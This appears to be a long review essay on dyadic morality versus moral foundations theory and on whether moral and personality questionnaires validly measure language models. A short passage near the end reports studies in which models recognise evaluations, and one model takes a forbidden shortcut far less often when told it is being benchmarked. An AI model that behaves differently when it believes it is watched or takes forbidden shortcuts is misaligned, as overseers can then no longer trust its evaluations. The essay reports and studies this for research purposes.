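The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, who developed the theory with others, define harm as damage that an intentional agent causes to a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever is damaged. An act should seem more wrong the more clearly the agent intended it and caused the damage, and the more capable of suffering the patient seems. A chief executive hitting a two-year-old in the face is close to the maximum on all three. A one-year-old squashing an ant is near the bottom, because toddlers do little planning and ants don't seem to feel much.

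The act must also break a norm and arouse negative feelings. Spitting into one's own soup at a restaurant does both, but it doesn't seem morally wrong. According to the theory, this is because the act has no victim.

Harm counts if an observer perceives it, whether or not an outsider would agree that it exists. The Brahmins Shweder studied, for example, thought it immoral for a son to eat meat just after his father's death. They believed that the son's vegetarian diet cleansed his father of the pollution of death, so a son who ate chicken condemned his father's soul to suffer. Someone who does not believe in souls sees no victim and nothing wrong with eating the chicken.

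A theory based on perceived harm alone can allow for many values because cultures disagree about who can act intentionally, who can suffer and what causes damage. People can therefore come to moralize almost anything. Being late for a job interview is merely foolish, but being late for one's daughter's wedding is wrong because it hurts her. Schein and Gray accept that people care about purity and loyalty. They compare the foundations to musical genres, which are useful for sorting songs but do not correspond to separate mechanisms in the listener.

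They also think the influence runs in both directions. Perceived harm makes an act seem wrong, and when an act seems wrong, people infer a victim, a process they call dyadic completion. The second claim makes the first harder to test, because if the people who condemn an act most also see the most harm in it, the perceived harm may have caused the condemnation or resulted from it.

### Victims in "harmless" wrongs

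Part of the case for a separate purity foundation comes from an unpublished study that Haidt and others conducted in 2000. They told participants about a brother and sister who have sex once, secretly and consensually, with no ill effects. Participants condemned the act but struggled to say why, and many psychologists concluded that something other than harm must explain the reaction.

That conclusion assumes participants believed the story. In a 1993 study by Haidt and two colleagues, 45% of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil called consensual incest universally wrong, and 59% named someone it would harm. Edward Royzman and others repeated the later experiment in 2015 and asked participants whether they believed the siblings would suffer no bad consequences. The participants did not believe this, even after the researchers argued the point with them in interviews.

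People could still be inventing victims afterwards to justify a feeling. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014 by having participants rate the harm in clearly harmful acts such as murder, clearly harmless ones such as taking the bus, and supposedly harmless wrongs such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Half had to answer at once, and half had plenty of time and were told to think carefully. Those who answered at once perceived more harm. If people invented victims only by reasoning, more time should have produced more of them. The experiment shows that people perceive harm quickly, but not that they perceive it before they condemn the act, since an instant sense that something is bad could raise ratings of both harm and wrongness.

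Opposition to genetically modified food provides a real-world test of whether perceived harm explains purity judgments. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin had argued that most opponents reject such food absolutely, whatever its consequences, as one might expect if their concern were purity. *No absolutism here* (2016) points out that in their data, perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did, even among the absolute opponents. Perceived harm accounted for about 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. This is strong evidence against disgust as the main cause, but it is still a correlation between two opinions about the same food.

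### Strange scenarios and mild ones

In 2015 Gray and Keeney argued that researchers who compared harm with purity had mostly compared ordinary, serious acts with strange, milder ones. Typical purity scenarios had people rolling in urine or selling their souls. Any difference in how participants judged the two kinds of act might therefore come from strangeness or severity.

A difference in severity alone can look like a difference in mental process. Earlier researchers found that intent affects people's judgments of incest less than their judgments of killing, and took this as a sign of separate mental processes. But the same pattern could appear if people followed a single rule and halved their condemnation of anything done by accident. If they rated intentional murder 4 for wrongness and intentional incest 3, they would rate the accidental versions 2 and 1.5. Intent would then make a difference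 of 2 points for murder and 1.5 for incest, even though the rule is the same.

Gray and Keeney's objection applies only partly to the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The purity scenes in the vignettes had the highest average wrongness rating of any foundation, so they are not milder than the care scenes, though they may well be stranger.

Perceived harm also predicted how strongly people condemned the purity scenarios, with a correlation of 0.70. That accounts for about half of the variation. Some of the rest is measurement error, but other causes may also contribute.

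Judgments of harm and purity may differ in how they respond to the amount of wrongdoing. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people condemn harmful acts more when they are larger or more frequent, while judgments of purity violations such as sacrilege change relatively little. Strangeness does not seem to explain this difference, because judgments of acts that were both strange and harmful depended on magnitude, just as they did for ordinary harm. This difference is better evidence for a separate process than a difference in average ratings, because a milder version of the same process should still respond to the amount of harm.

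Defenders of dyadic morality could answer that some perceived harms do not vary in degree. If every sacrilege damns a soul, a small one does as much harm as a large one. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants how much harm they saw in each version.

Suicide is a useful case because hardly anyone doubts that it does serious harm. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) argued, against Gray, that purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide. If they are right, people can condemn even an act with an obvious victim mostly for reasons other than harm.

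### What purity means

In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed the research published from 1990 to 2019. Articles that named purity in the title or abstract rose from 3 in the first 15 years to 215 in the next 15. They counted about nine meanings of purity, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. The acts that researchers had used as examples included keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing mismatched clothes.

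They think the meanings vary so much because psychologists define purity by what it is not, namely obvious harm to another person. Their verdicts on four common claims about purity are increasingly negative:

- There is strong evidence that purity is important in moral rhetoric.
- The evidence that it varies between cultures is ambiguous.
- There is relatively little evidence that it is one coherent construct.
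- There is no good evidence that a distinct mental mechanism produces purity judgments.

The third verdict is consistent with Zakharin and Bates's finding that the MFQ's purity items split into two groups. Rottman and Young's results make the fourth harder to accept without qualification.

Even if purity is not a single category, perceived harm need not explain all moral judgment. Morality could instead consist of many overlapping rules, or of solutions to problems of cooperation. The objection to purity can also apply to harm, because a category that covers a broken arm, a lost soul and damage to the social order is hardly more uniform than one that covers sacrilege and mismatched clothes.

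### Whether "harm" covers too much

Jesse Graham published a comment on Gray and Keeney's paper in 2015. That August, Schein and Gray wrote in the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* that their experiments had "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the society's website and compared dyadic morality to the Volkswagen diesel engines that behaved differently during emissions tests.

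Their main objection is that Gray and Schein claim that all morality comes down to perceived harm but test a different claim, that harm is more common, important or accessible than other concerns. For instance, when Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, over 90% named a harmful act. In another experiment, the more strongly participants associated words such as "incest" with immorality, the more they associated them with harm instead of disloyalty. Both results support the claim that harm is central, but neither shows that purity concerns are just concerns about harm.

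Haidt, Graham and Ditto also say that Schein and Gray exaggerated MFT's claims. Schein and Gray tested it as a theory of five mental modules that each work alone, so that seeing harm in an impure act would refute it. According to Haidt and his colleagues, MFT is only the claim that evolution prepared people to moralize certain kinds of concern, and an act can trigger two of these at once.

The political experiments also have a statistical weakness. Schein and Gray ran seven, found few significant differences between liberals and conservatives, and concluded that both sides share one moral template. The samples had only 79 to 111 people, and the analysis counted moderates as conservatives. With 100 people, a study has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. Grouping moderates with conservatives would reduce that chance further, so the lack of significant differences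 is weak evidence for a shared template.

The most serious of these objections is that "harm" covers too much. SPSP's reply describes the concept as including personal, group, institutional and spiritual offenses. If disrespect harms authority and impurity harms the soul, every condemned act has a victim by definition, and no experiment could find an exception.

The theory can avoid this only if researchers let participants report what harm they perceive. It predicts that people will rarely keep condemning an act they themselves rate as harmless. That prediction could prove false, as long as participants do not use "harmful" to mean "bad". A careful study would therefore ask participants who suffers, how, and how badly before asking for an overall rating of harm.

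Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept dyadic completion and concede that harm is the most common moral concern in Western cultures, and perhaps in more traditional ones too. The remaining disagreement is about whether other concerns can produce condemnation independently of harm. They also point out that dyadic morality does not explain why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places.

### Who can be a victim

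Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), including Gray, give the most recent answer in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. They use twelve studies to explain political disagreement by assumptions of vulnerability, or beliefs about who is especially likely to suffer harm or mistreatment. The studies cover four groups of possible victims: the environment, marginalized people, the powerful (such as police officers and executives) and the divine.

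Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports that among 932 people, and again among 1,832 religious Americans, liberals rated the environment and marginalized people as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. Both sides rated immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but liberals saw a much wider gap. The same divide appeared when 403 people rated only abstract definitions of the four groups, so it is not just a reaction to words such as "police". In another study, 186 people chose which charities should receive real money, and their vulnerability ratings predicted their choices.

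Another 484 people completed measures of vulnerability and of moral foundations and gave their views on eight political issues. Vulnerability helped predict those views even after the researchers took the foundations into account, and it was a much stronger predictor than the foundations on issues about the environment and marginalized groups. Across the project, Womick and colleagues report that vulnerability "usually" explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did.

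The comparison gives vulnerability an advantage because the vulnerability questions are closer to the issues. A question about whether transgender people are vulnerable is close to a question about transgender rights, while the MFQ's questions are about cruelty or respect for authority in general. A fairer test would use foundation items about the same groups, as Voelkel and Brandt did when they reworded the MFQ.

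Some vulnerability ratings may also express the values they are supposed to explain. In one study, 400 participants judged scenarios that included students burning an American flag, and rated how vulnerable the flag was. Since a flag cannot feel pain, someone who calls it highly vulnerable may be expressing loyalty to the country. The rating would then predict condemnation because it reflects loyalty, which is the explanation MFT would give.

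An experiment with 506 people avoids this problem by changing perceived vulnerability directly. Participants read about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less wrong, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more wrong. So attention to vulnerability can change a moral judgment. But MFT also treats refusing to help a homeless person as a matter of care. To decide between the theories, researchers would need the same result for a purity or loyalty violation.

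### A formula for language models

One purity scene in the Moral Foundations Vignettes describes a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. Suppose a language model rates this 1 out of 4 for wrongness, well below the human average for purity scenes. The rating doesn't show whether the model gives purity little weight or identifies no victim, since the chicken is dead and nobody else seems to be involved.

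Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, offers a way to write the difference down. The paper turns the theory into equations that AI systems could use, and its formula for perceived wrongness is

*W* = *k* (*A* × *P* × *H*)^α.

*A* is how intentional the agent seems, *P* is how vulnerable the patient seems, and *H* is how clearly the act causes harm. The exponent α represents how readily a community becomes outraged. The weight *k* depends on the kind of act and is above 1 for acts such as breaking a sacred taboo. Because the three perceptions are multiplied, an act with no vulnerable patient has a wrongness of zero, which is why damaging a rock does not seem immoral.

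This example uses invented values for the chicken scene (*A* = 0.9, *H* = 0.5, α = 0.5) and multiplies *W* by 4 to match the vignettes' scale. A respondent who sees hardly any victim (*P* = 0.1) and no taboo (*k* = 1) gives a rating of 0.85. The rating rises to a more typical 2.55 if the respondent sees either a highly vulnerable victim, perhaps a future dinner guest (*P* = 0.9, *k* = 1), or hardly any victim but a strong taboo (*P* = 0.1, *k* = 3).

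The second way looks much like a purity foundation. Schein and Gray allow disgust and cultural norms to strengthen a judgment once someone perceives harm. But if a taboo can triple the wrongness of an act with almost no victim, perceived harm no longer explains most of that wrongness.

The equations also need separate variables for the agent and the victim. According to the theory, people tend to see someone as either an agent or a victim, so they feel little sympathy for a villain who had an unhappy childhood. Varshney writes this as *A* ∝ 1/*P* and applies it before calculating wrongness. Taken literally, this makes *A* × *P* constant, so wrongness depends only on *H*, *k* and α. The examples concern a single person's agency and vulnerability, but the wrongness formula multiplies one person's agency by another's vulnerability.

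Varshney proposes asking one or more language models to rate the agent's capacity for planning, the patient's capacity for feeling pain, and how far the act causes harm, and then calculating wrongness from the ratings. Varshney recommends that the prompt describe a particular community, because an average of groups as different as young people in Tokyo and farmers in Peru would not represent anyone. The paper cites 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that models can identify the agent, patient and harm in a written scene, but it presents no ratings of its own and does not defend the theory against its rivals. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, had already suggested dyadic morality as an alternative to MFT for shaping models' values, on the grounds that it leaves more room for context.

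### Separating harm from purity

Asking a model who suffers in the chicken scene is a useful start, but its answer could simply justify a rating it would have given anyway. A better test varies the amount of harm and the type of violation independently. The four scenes below do this, with invented ratings from 0 to 4. In the last two, the guests do not know what they are eating.

| What the man does | Perceived harm | Wrongness if only harm counts | Wrongness if purity also counts |
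|---|---|---|---|
| Has sex with a frozen chicken, then eats it alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Dresses a frozen chicken in doll's clothes, then eats it alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Has sex with a frozen chicken, then serves it to guests | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Serves guests chicken that he knows is spoiled | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The doll's clothes are there to check for strangeness. If a respondent condemns that scene as much as the first one, the sexual act is not the reason. A real test would need many sets of scenes, covering all the foundations, and separate ratings of wrongness, harm and strangeness. With a language model, each question should go in a new conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next. The researcher could then estimate

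wrongness = *a* + *b* × harm + *c* × purity + *d* × strangeness,

where purity is 1 for a purity violation and 0 otherwise. Dyadic morality in its strong form predicts that *c* will be about zero. MFT predicts that it will be positive for respondents who care about purity. In the last column of the table, it is 1.5.

The same scenes could test Varshney's version, in which a taboo multiplies the effect of harm instead of adding to it. If the sexual act doubled the wrongness rating, it would add 0.2 points when the man eats alone and 2.0 points when he serves guests.

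People would have to rate the scenes too. If they rated the first scene as much more harmful than the model did, and harm affected both sets of wrongness ratings equally, the model's mild rating would reflect a different view of who gets hurt. If people and the model gave the same harm ratings but people still rated the act as more wrong, a difference in concern about purity would be the better explanation. Researchers have claimed that the internal geometry of language models refutes harm-based theories, but their evidence does not show how harmful a model would rate a particular scene.

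The low loyalty ratings in Kirgis's study can be read in the same two ways, because many loyalty scenes have no obvious victim. For example, it is not clear who suffers when the mayor praises the neighboring town. A researcher could add that the remark drives customers away from local shops, and compare it with a mistake that loses the shops as much business but involves no disloyalty. A model that rated the two alike would be responding to the damage, while one that rated the mayor's remark as worse would be giving some weight to loyalty itself.

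## What a language model's answers reflect

A questionnaire that is valid for people could still measure something else in a language model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses a strict definition, under which a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has it and changes in it change the score. Both conditions are plausible for people answering the MFQ's purity items, since people who are easily disgusted score higher. Nobody has established either condition for a language model. Its purity score might come from what its training text says about chastity, from training not to claim human feelings, or from signs in the prompt that the question belongs to a test.

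### What counts as a respondent

Psychologists infer factors from differences between people, so researchers who study language models this way must first decide what corresponds to a person. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* asks whether a model is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Earlier studies had assumed one or the other, and the choice determines what a factor would mean.

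| Respondent | Why the answers differ | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a model, with each item in a new conversation | Chance | Nothing, because the items would not correlate |
| One run of a model, with all items in one conversation | Chance, and the answers already given | How far the model keeps its answers consistent |
| A model playing one character | The characters | How opinions go together in the people it imitates |
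| One model among many | Training | How language models differ from one another |

In the first case, the software draws each answer independently. Drawing a 5 instead of a 4 for the item on cruelty has no effect on the draw for the item on compassion. Across many runs the two items will correlate at about zero, even if the model rates both very highly. An analysis of such runs could not find a care factor even if the model had something like a care foundation.

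Early studies mostly repeated one prompt. In 2024, *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* objected that this is like asking one participant the same question repeatedly. It used moral judgments to show that simple prompts fail to reproduce the variety in human answers. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an extreme case, in which researchers ran a moral foundations survey on GPT-3.5 1,030 times. The model's answer for its own politics was strongly conservative in 99.6% of the runs, and strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

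A model's answers vary more when it is asked to play different characters. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) collected 1,250 responses by combining different short biographies with different instructions, and used them to check whether personality tests were valid for models. But that variety comes from the biographies. In 2022, Gabriel Simmons found that when a prompt gave language models a liberal or conservative identity, their moral explanations used that side's moral language. If a model rates both loyalty and purity highly when it plays conservatives, the two scores will correlate across characters. This shows that the model has learned the association from text about people, but its answers may not show the same pattern when it isn't assigned a character.

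### Looking for human personality factors

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* compared 365 British people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One of its two questionnaires measures six personality traits with 60 items. The six-factor model fitted even the people's answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75, although a looser analysis grouped most of the items under their intended traits. The software estimated impossible correlations greater than 1 for GPT-3.5 and found no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers had to leave it out.

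These runs differed mostly by chance, like the 100 runs of GPT-4 described earlier, so the failure is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 has stable traits.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had the models play characters and did not find the factors seen in people's answers either. Llama 2's answers had an average alpha of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for people, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have thought the test worked better on Llama 2. But a factor model with one factor for each trait fit Llama 2's answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.49.

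The study also measured how readily models agree with opposite statements. Suppose a model rates itself 4 out of 5 on being talkative and 4 on being quiet. Reversing the second rating makes it 2, so the model's agreement bias is 4 minus 2, or 2. Among about a million people who had taken a 50-item personality test online, the average bias was close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, higher than 89% of the people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of about 1.5.

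All these models are now old. When Gemma 4 answered as particular people, it reproduced the five groups of personality items. This suggests that newer models imitate human patterns better, but better imitation would not show what a model's own answers measure.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, treated each model as one respondent. They gave 50 models from 16 developers a large set of questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other subjects, and analyzed 45 of them. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent each item in a separate request, and the main prompt did not say who the respondent was supposed to be.

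The researchers reduced each of the 45 questionnaires to one score per model, using the main factor or component in the models' own answers instead of the published scoring key. They put the scores on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, the method Kirgis used on the vignettes. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second explained 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than 0.50, positively or negatively.

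Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension, because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims an inner life. They support this reading in three ways:

- **Wording.** Items whose ratings rose with a model's position on the component tended to resemble words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief". This accounted for only about 7% of the differences between items.
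- **Answering as a human.** When the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human, the models disagreed much less, and the typical variance of an item fell by 61%. The largest reductions included items on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave extra weight to items with large reductions correlated with the component at 0.864. Both scores use the same original answers, however, so they would agree to some extent anyway.
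- **Human ratings.** Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated what each of 300 items would imply about a person who agreed with it. For the 289 items that could be matched, inner-life content was associated with a more positive correlation with the component (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), and social desirability with a more negative one (−0.41).

Models that scored high on the component tended to rate statements about inner experience higher and statements that make a person look good lower. Social desirability had the stronger association with the component, so the name "Pinocchio" is rather one-sided. Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component.

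The answer scales may have hidden part of the pattern. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit," come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard answer scale runs from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that numbering, a negative correlation means that models at the high end agreed with the statement more. The items would then fit the inner-life reading instead of contradicting it.

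The 47.1% figure describes only the 45 summary scores, which leave out the questionnaires' other dimensions. A personality test with six traits, for instance, contributes one number. No people answered the same 45 questionnaires, so the study can't show that the component is unique to machines. People also tend to present themselves favorably across different questionnaires.

The 50 models may not be independent, because models from one developer may share training data and methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied 19 of them. If every developer had supplied five models whose scores correlated at 0.5, the 50 would estimate an average only as precisely as about 17 independent models (50/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). The problem may be smaller on this component, where scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05, because models from the same developer differed widely. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, while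 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54.

### The MFQ among the 45

The 30-item MFQ was one of the questionnaires. Only 34 of the 50 models gave a usable answer to every item, and their answers yielded two dimensions instead of five. The paper doesn't list which items belong to which dimension, so we can't tell whether the two correspond to the individualizing and binding foundations. The analysis covered 32 items, evidently because the two attention checks stayed in, and 34 models are far too few to establish the structure of that many items.

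The first dimension of the MFQ accounted for 23.5% of the variation in the models' answers. For comparison, the researchers included the Gavagai scale, eight items about a made-up quality, which an earlier paper had called "a valid and reliable measure of nothing". Its first dimension accounted for 27.9%. The percentages depend on the number of items, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the Gavagai scale has a stronger common dimension. But the result shows that a common dimension in models' answers does not prove that the items measure anything.

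Plisiecki and colleagues don't list the MFQ among the questionnaires most closely tied to the shared component. Its summary score also leaves out much of the variation in the items, which could include real differences in moral outlook. So the study doesn't show that moral profiles are an illusion, but it does give researchers another explanation to rule out before they attribute a difference between two models' purity scores to a difference in values. They could test that explanation by giving the same models a questionnaire about bodily sensations and checking whether the purity difference remains after adjusting for those answers.

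### Items and norms in the training data

Most people who fill in the MFQ have never seen the scoring key, but a language model may have been trained on the items, the key and decades of published results. Lin lists this exposure as a threat to validity, because a model may reproduce what it has learned about a test instead of responding to the content of the items.

A model could produce a plausible liberal profile on the MFQ just from the averages printed on the form and the many papers that compare liberals with conservatives. If it answered as different characters, it could even reproduce the expected five factors, because its training text describes which items belong together. A good fit to those factors would then partly reflect what the model had learned about the theory.

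*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, by Peereboom and colleagues, allows a check on whether familiarity with a test gives structure to a model's answers. Its second questionnaire, on dark traits such as sadism, was published in December 2021, three months after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. Neither model's answers to it shared enough variation to justify a factor analysis, whereas their answers to the older personality test did. This difference would be expected if familiarity supplied some of the structure. But the newer questionnaire also contains items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", which a chatbot will probably reject every time, and that alone could remove the variation.

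A cleaner test would pair each MFQ item with a new one of similar meaning and severity, written after the model's training data ended. People would rate both sets first, to confirm that the new items work like the old ones. If the model's profile appeared only on the published items, recognition of those items would be the likely cause.

### Answering in what looks like a test

A questionnaire can still be valid when the respondent knows it is a test. Human respondents know this too, and their average scores already include some flattering answers. But a language model's developer may have trained it on many tests, so its answers on a test may be unusually good, or at least unusually careful.

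*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with some independence. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

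A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing its answer. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes how often a model recognizes a test from how much this changes its behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about the size or direction of the effect.

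In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment used a single task chosen because it was likely to show a change.

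None of this evidence comes from moral questionnaires, and most published MFQ studies used older models. But a questionnaire is much easier to recognize as a test than a programming task. Plisiecki and colleagues even began their main prompt by telling the model that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. Researchers could repeat peralice's comparison using the MFQ, adding the line about a benchmark to half the runs. A change in the profile would show that the answers depend on the apparent setting. An unchanged profile would be harder to interpret, because the questionnaire might have been recognizable as a test even without the added line.

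### What a better questionnaire would repair

Better items would remove several faults that the MFQ has with both people and models. A single question format would stop relevance ratings from forming their own factor, and separate scales for chastity and disgust would make a purity score easier to interpret. Reverse-scored items would expose a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, but wouldn't fully correct for it. If a model gives 4 out of 5 to a statement about compassion and 4 to its opposite, the corrected score is 3, the middle of the scale. The researcher has learned that the original 4 meant little, but still doesn't know how much weight the model gives to compassion.

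New items would also prevent models from recognizing questions they saw in training, but only until the next generation of models is trained on the paper that publishes them. Rewording the items cannot turn one model into a sample of respondents, and a more polished questionnaire would still look like a test.

Changes that improve a questionnaire for people can make it worse for models. The MFQ-2 includes statements about emotional reactions, such as a care item about being pained to see someone ignore another person's needs. A model trained not to claim feelings may rate this item low and still give great weight to other people's needs when it gives advice. The Moral Foundations Vignettes avoid this problem because respondents rate how wrong an act is and don't have to claim any feelings.

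## Whether scores predict what a model does

A test has ecological validity if its scores agree with behavior in realistic use. Two recent studies of language models found little such agreement. Only one of them used the MFQ, and that study's measure of moral behavior has faults that could hide a real connection. This matters in practice because people already use personality questionnaires to compare language models and inform claims about AI governance (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026, *Personality Without Persons?*).

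### Three questionnaires and three tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ and two questionnaires about prejudice to 17 models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent each item separately, ran everything five times, and then gave the models a realistic task to match each questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Task | What raises the task score |
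|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 items | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Words like "warm" for women and "ambitious" for men |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 items | Recommend neighborhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city | Better-off neighborhoods for white people |
| MFQ, 30 items | Give advice on everyday moral dilemmas | Advice that supports the foundation in question |

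If the questionnaires work, the models with the highest scores should also rank highest on the matching task.

### Reversing the answer options

The researchers first checked whether three small changes to the prompt altered the answers. They ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, paraphrased the items (so that "cruel" became "brutal"), or reversed the order of the answer options. After each change, they counted how many answers stayed exactly the same.

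Changing the punctuation had little effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers. After the paraphrasing, the models kept an average of 63% of their MFQ answers. A group of 144 Americans who answered both versions also changed many of their answers, and every model was within the normal human range on the MFQ. With the options reversed, the models kept an average of 58% of their MFQ answers, from 40% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Llama 3.1 70B. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers after the reversal, as would happen if it always picked the first option.

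Jung and colleagues accept the paraphrasing result but treat the reversal result as a sign of low reliability, although the two MFQ averages are close. They compared the first with people's consistency and the second with a perfect 100%, because earlier research had found that the order of options barely affects people. Their own participants never saw a reversed scale. Counting only exact matches is also a harsh test, since a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as one from 0 to 5. Still, changing the punctuation had little effect, which suggests that chance alone does not explain the changes. Andersen and Dichas also found that order matters, as reversing the scale roughly halved two models' distance from the Norwegian average. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging the answers from both orders.

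### Correlations between the questionnaires

The scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored high on racism tended to score high on sexism (a correlation of 0.47). Higher authority scores went with more benevolent sexism (0.43), the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, and higher fairness scores went with less hostile sexism (−0.37).

With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. None of the three correlations is that large, though all are in the expected direction. This pattern could also come from a general tendency to reject objectionable statements, or from the component shared by models' answers to many questionnaires.

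### Scores and behavior

For the moral task, Jung and colleagues collected 227 dilemmas. Those about care, fairness and loyalty came from an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas, and those about authority and purity came from posts on Reddit's advice forums. Software selected the posts closest in meaning to the MFQ items, GPT-4o condensed these posts, and a researcher removed the unsuitable ones. The models gave advice in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored a particular action. A model's score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported that foundation.

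One model, Centaur, could not follow the task instructions, which left 16 models. Questionnaire scores correlated negatively with task behavior for both sexism and racism, so models that showed more sexism or racism in the tasks tended to score lower for it on the questionnaires. For the moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. The researchers conclude that the questionnaires do not reflect how models behave.

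The results on prejudice have other possible explanations. A model can steer white people toward rich neighborhoods only if it knows which neighborhoods are rich. In an earlier version of the paper, the racial gap in recommendations was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, 1.43 for the 4B version and 2.56 for the 12B version. Larger models may know more about American cities and also be better trained to reject racist statements. If so, the questionnaire would still be a poor guide to behavior, but partly because the models differ in ability. The sexism measure is also flawed, because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". As a result, "her work" in a woman's letter raises the sexism score, while "his work" in a man's letter does not.

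### Weaknesses of the advice task

The earlier version of the paper also gives the advice scores of 12 open-weight models, which show how little the models differed.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest advice score | Highest advice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

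The highest- and lowest-scoring models on authority differ by about 7 dilemmas out of 60. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample of answers, and at that rate it would misjudge about 7 of the 60. Such errors could easily change the models' order unless they affected all models equally.

Models that take sides more often can also score higher. GPT-4o could label advice ambiguous, and ambiguous advice doesn't count as supporting the foundation. Suppose one model sides with authority in 30 of 60 dilemmas and against it in the other 30, while another sides with it in 20, against it in 20, and weighs both sides in the remaining 20. The first scores 0.50 and the second 0.33, even though neither leans toward or away from authority.

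Some dilemmas fit the MFQ badly. In one care dilemma, a family dog has bitten a child, and putting the dog down counts as the caring advice. A model that strongly agrees with the MFQ's care item about hurting defenseless animals might well advise sparing the dog. In a loyalty dilemma, an employee wonders whether to report an underperforming colleague, and reporting counts as loyal. In the MFQ's loyalty items, standing by family members who have done wrong counts as loyal, which suggests the opposite advice.

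The wording of the dilemmas can also affect the scores. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models favored inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the dilemmas were logically identical. In the examples Jung and colleagues print, the advice that supports authority or fairness is not to do something, such as pass on information that a boss has withheld, while the advice that supports care, loyalty or purity is to act. If the other dilemmas are similar, a general preference for inaction would raise the scores for authority and fairness and lower the other three.

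Finally, although the study gives no reason to trust the MFQ as a predictor of advice, 16 models from four developers are too few to rule out a useful connection. If the observed correlation for a foundation were 0.1, the true one could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6.

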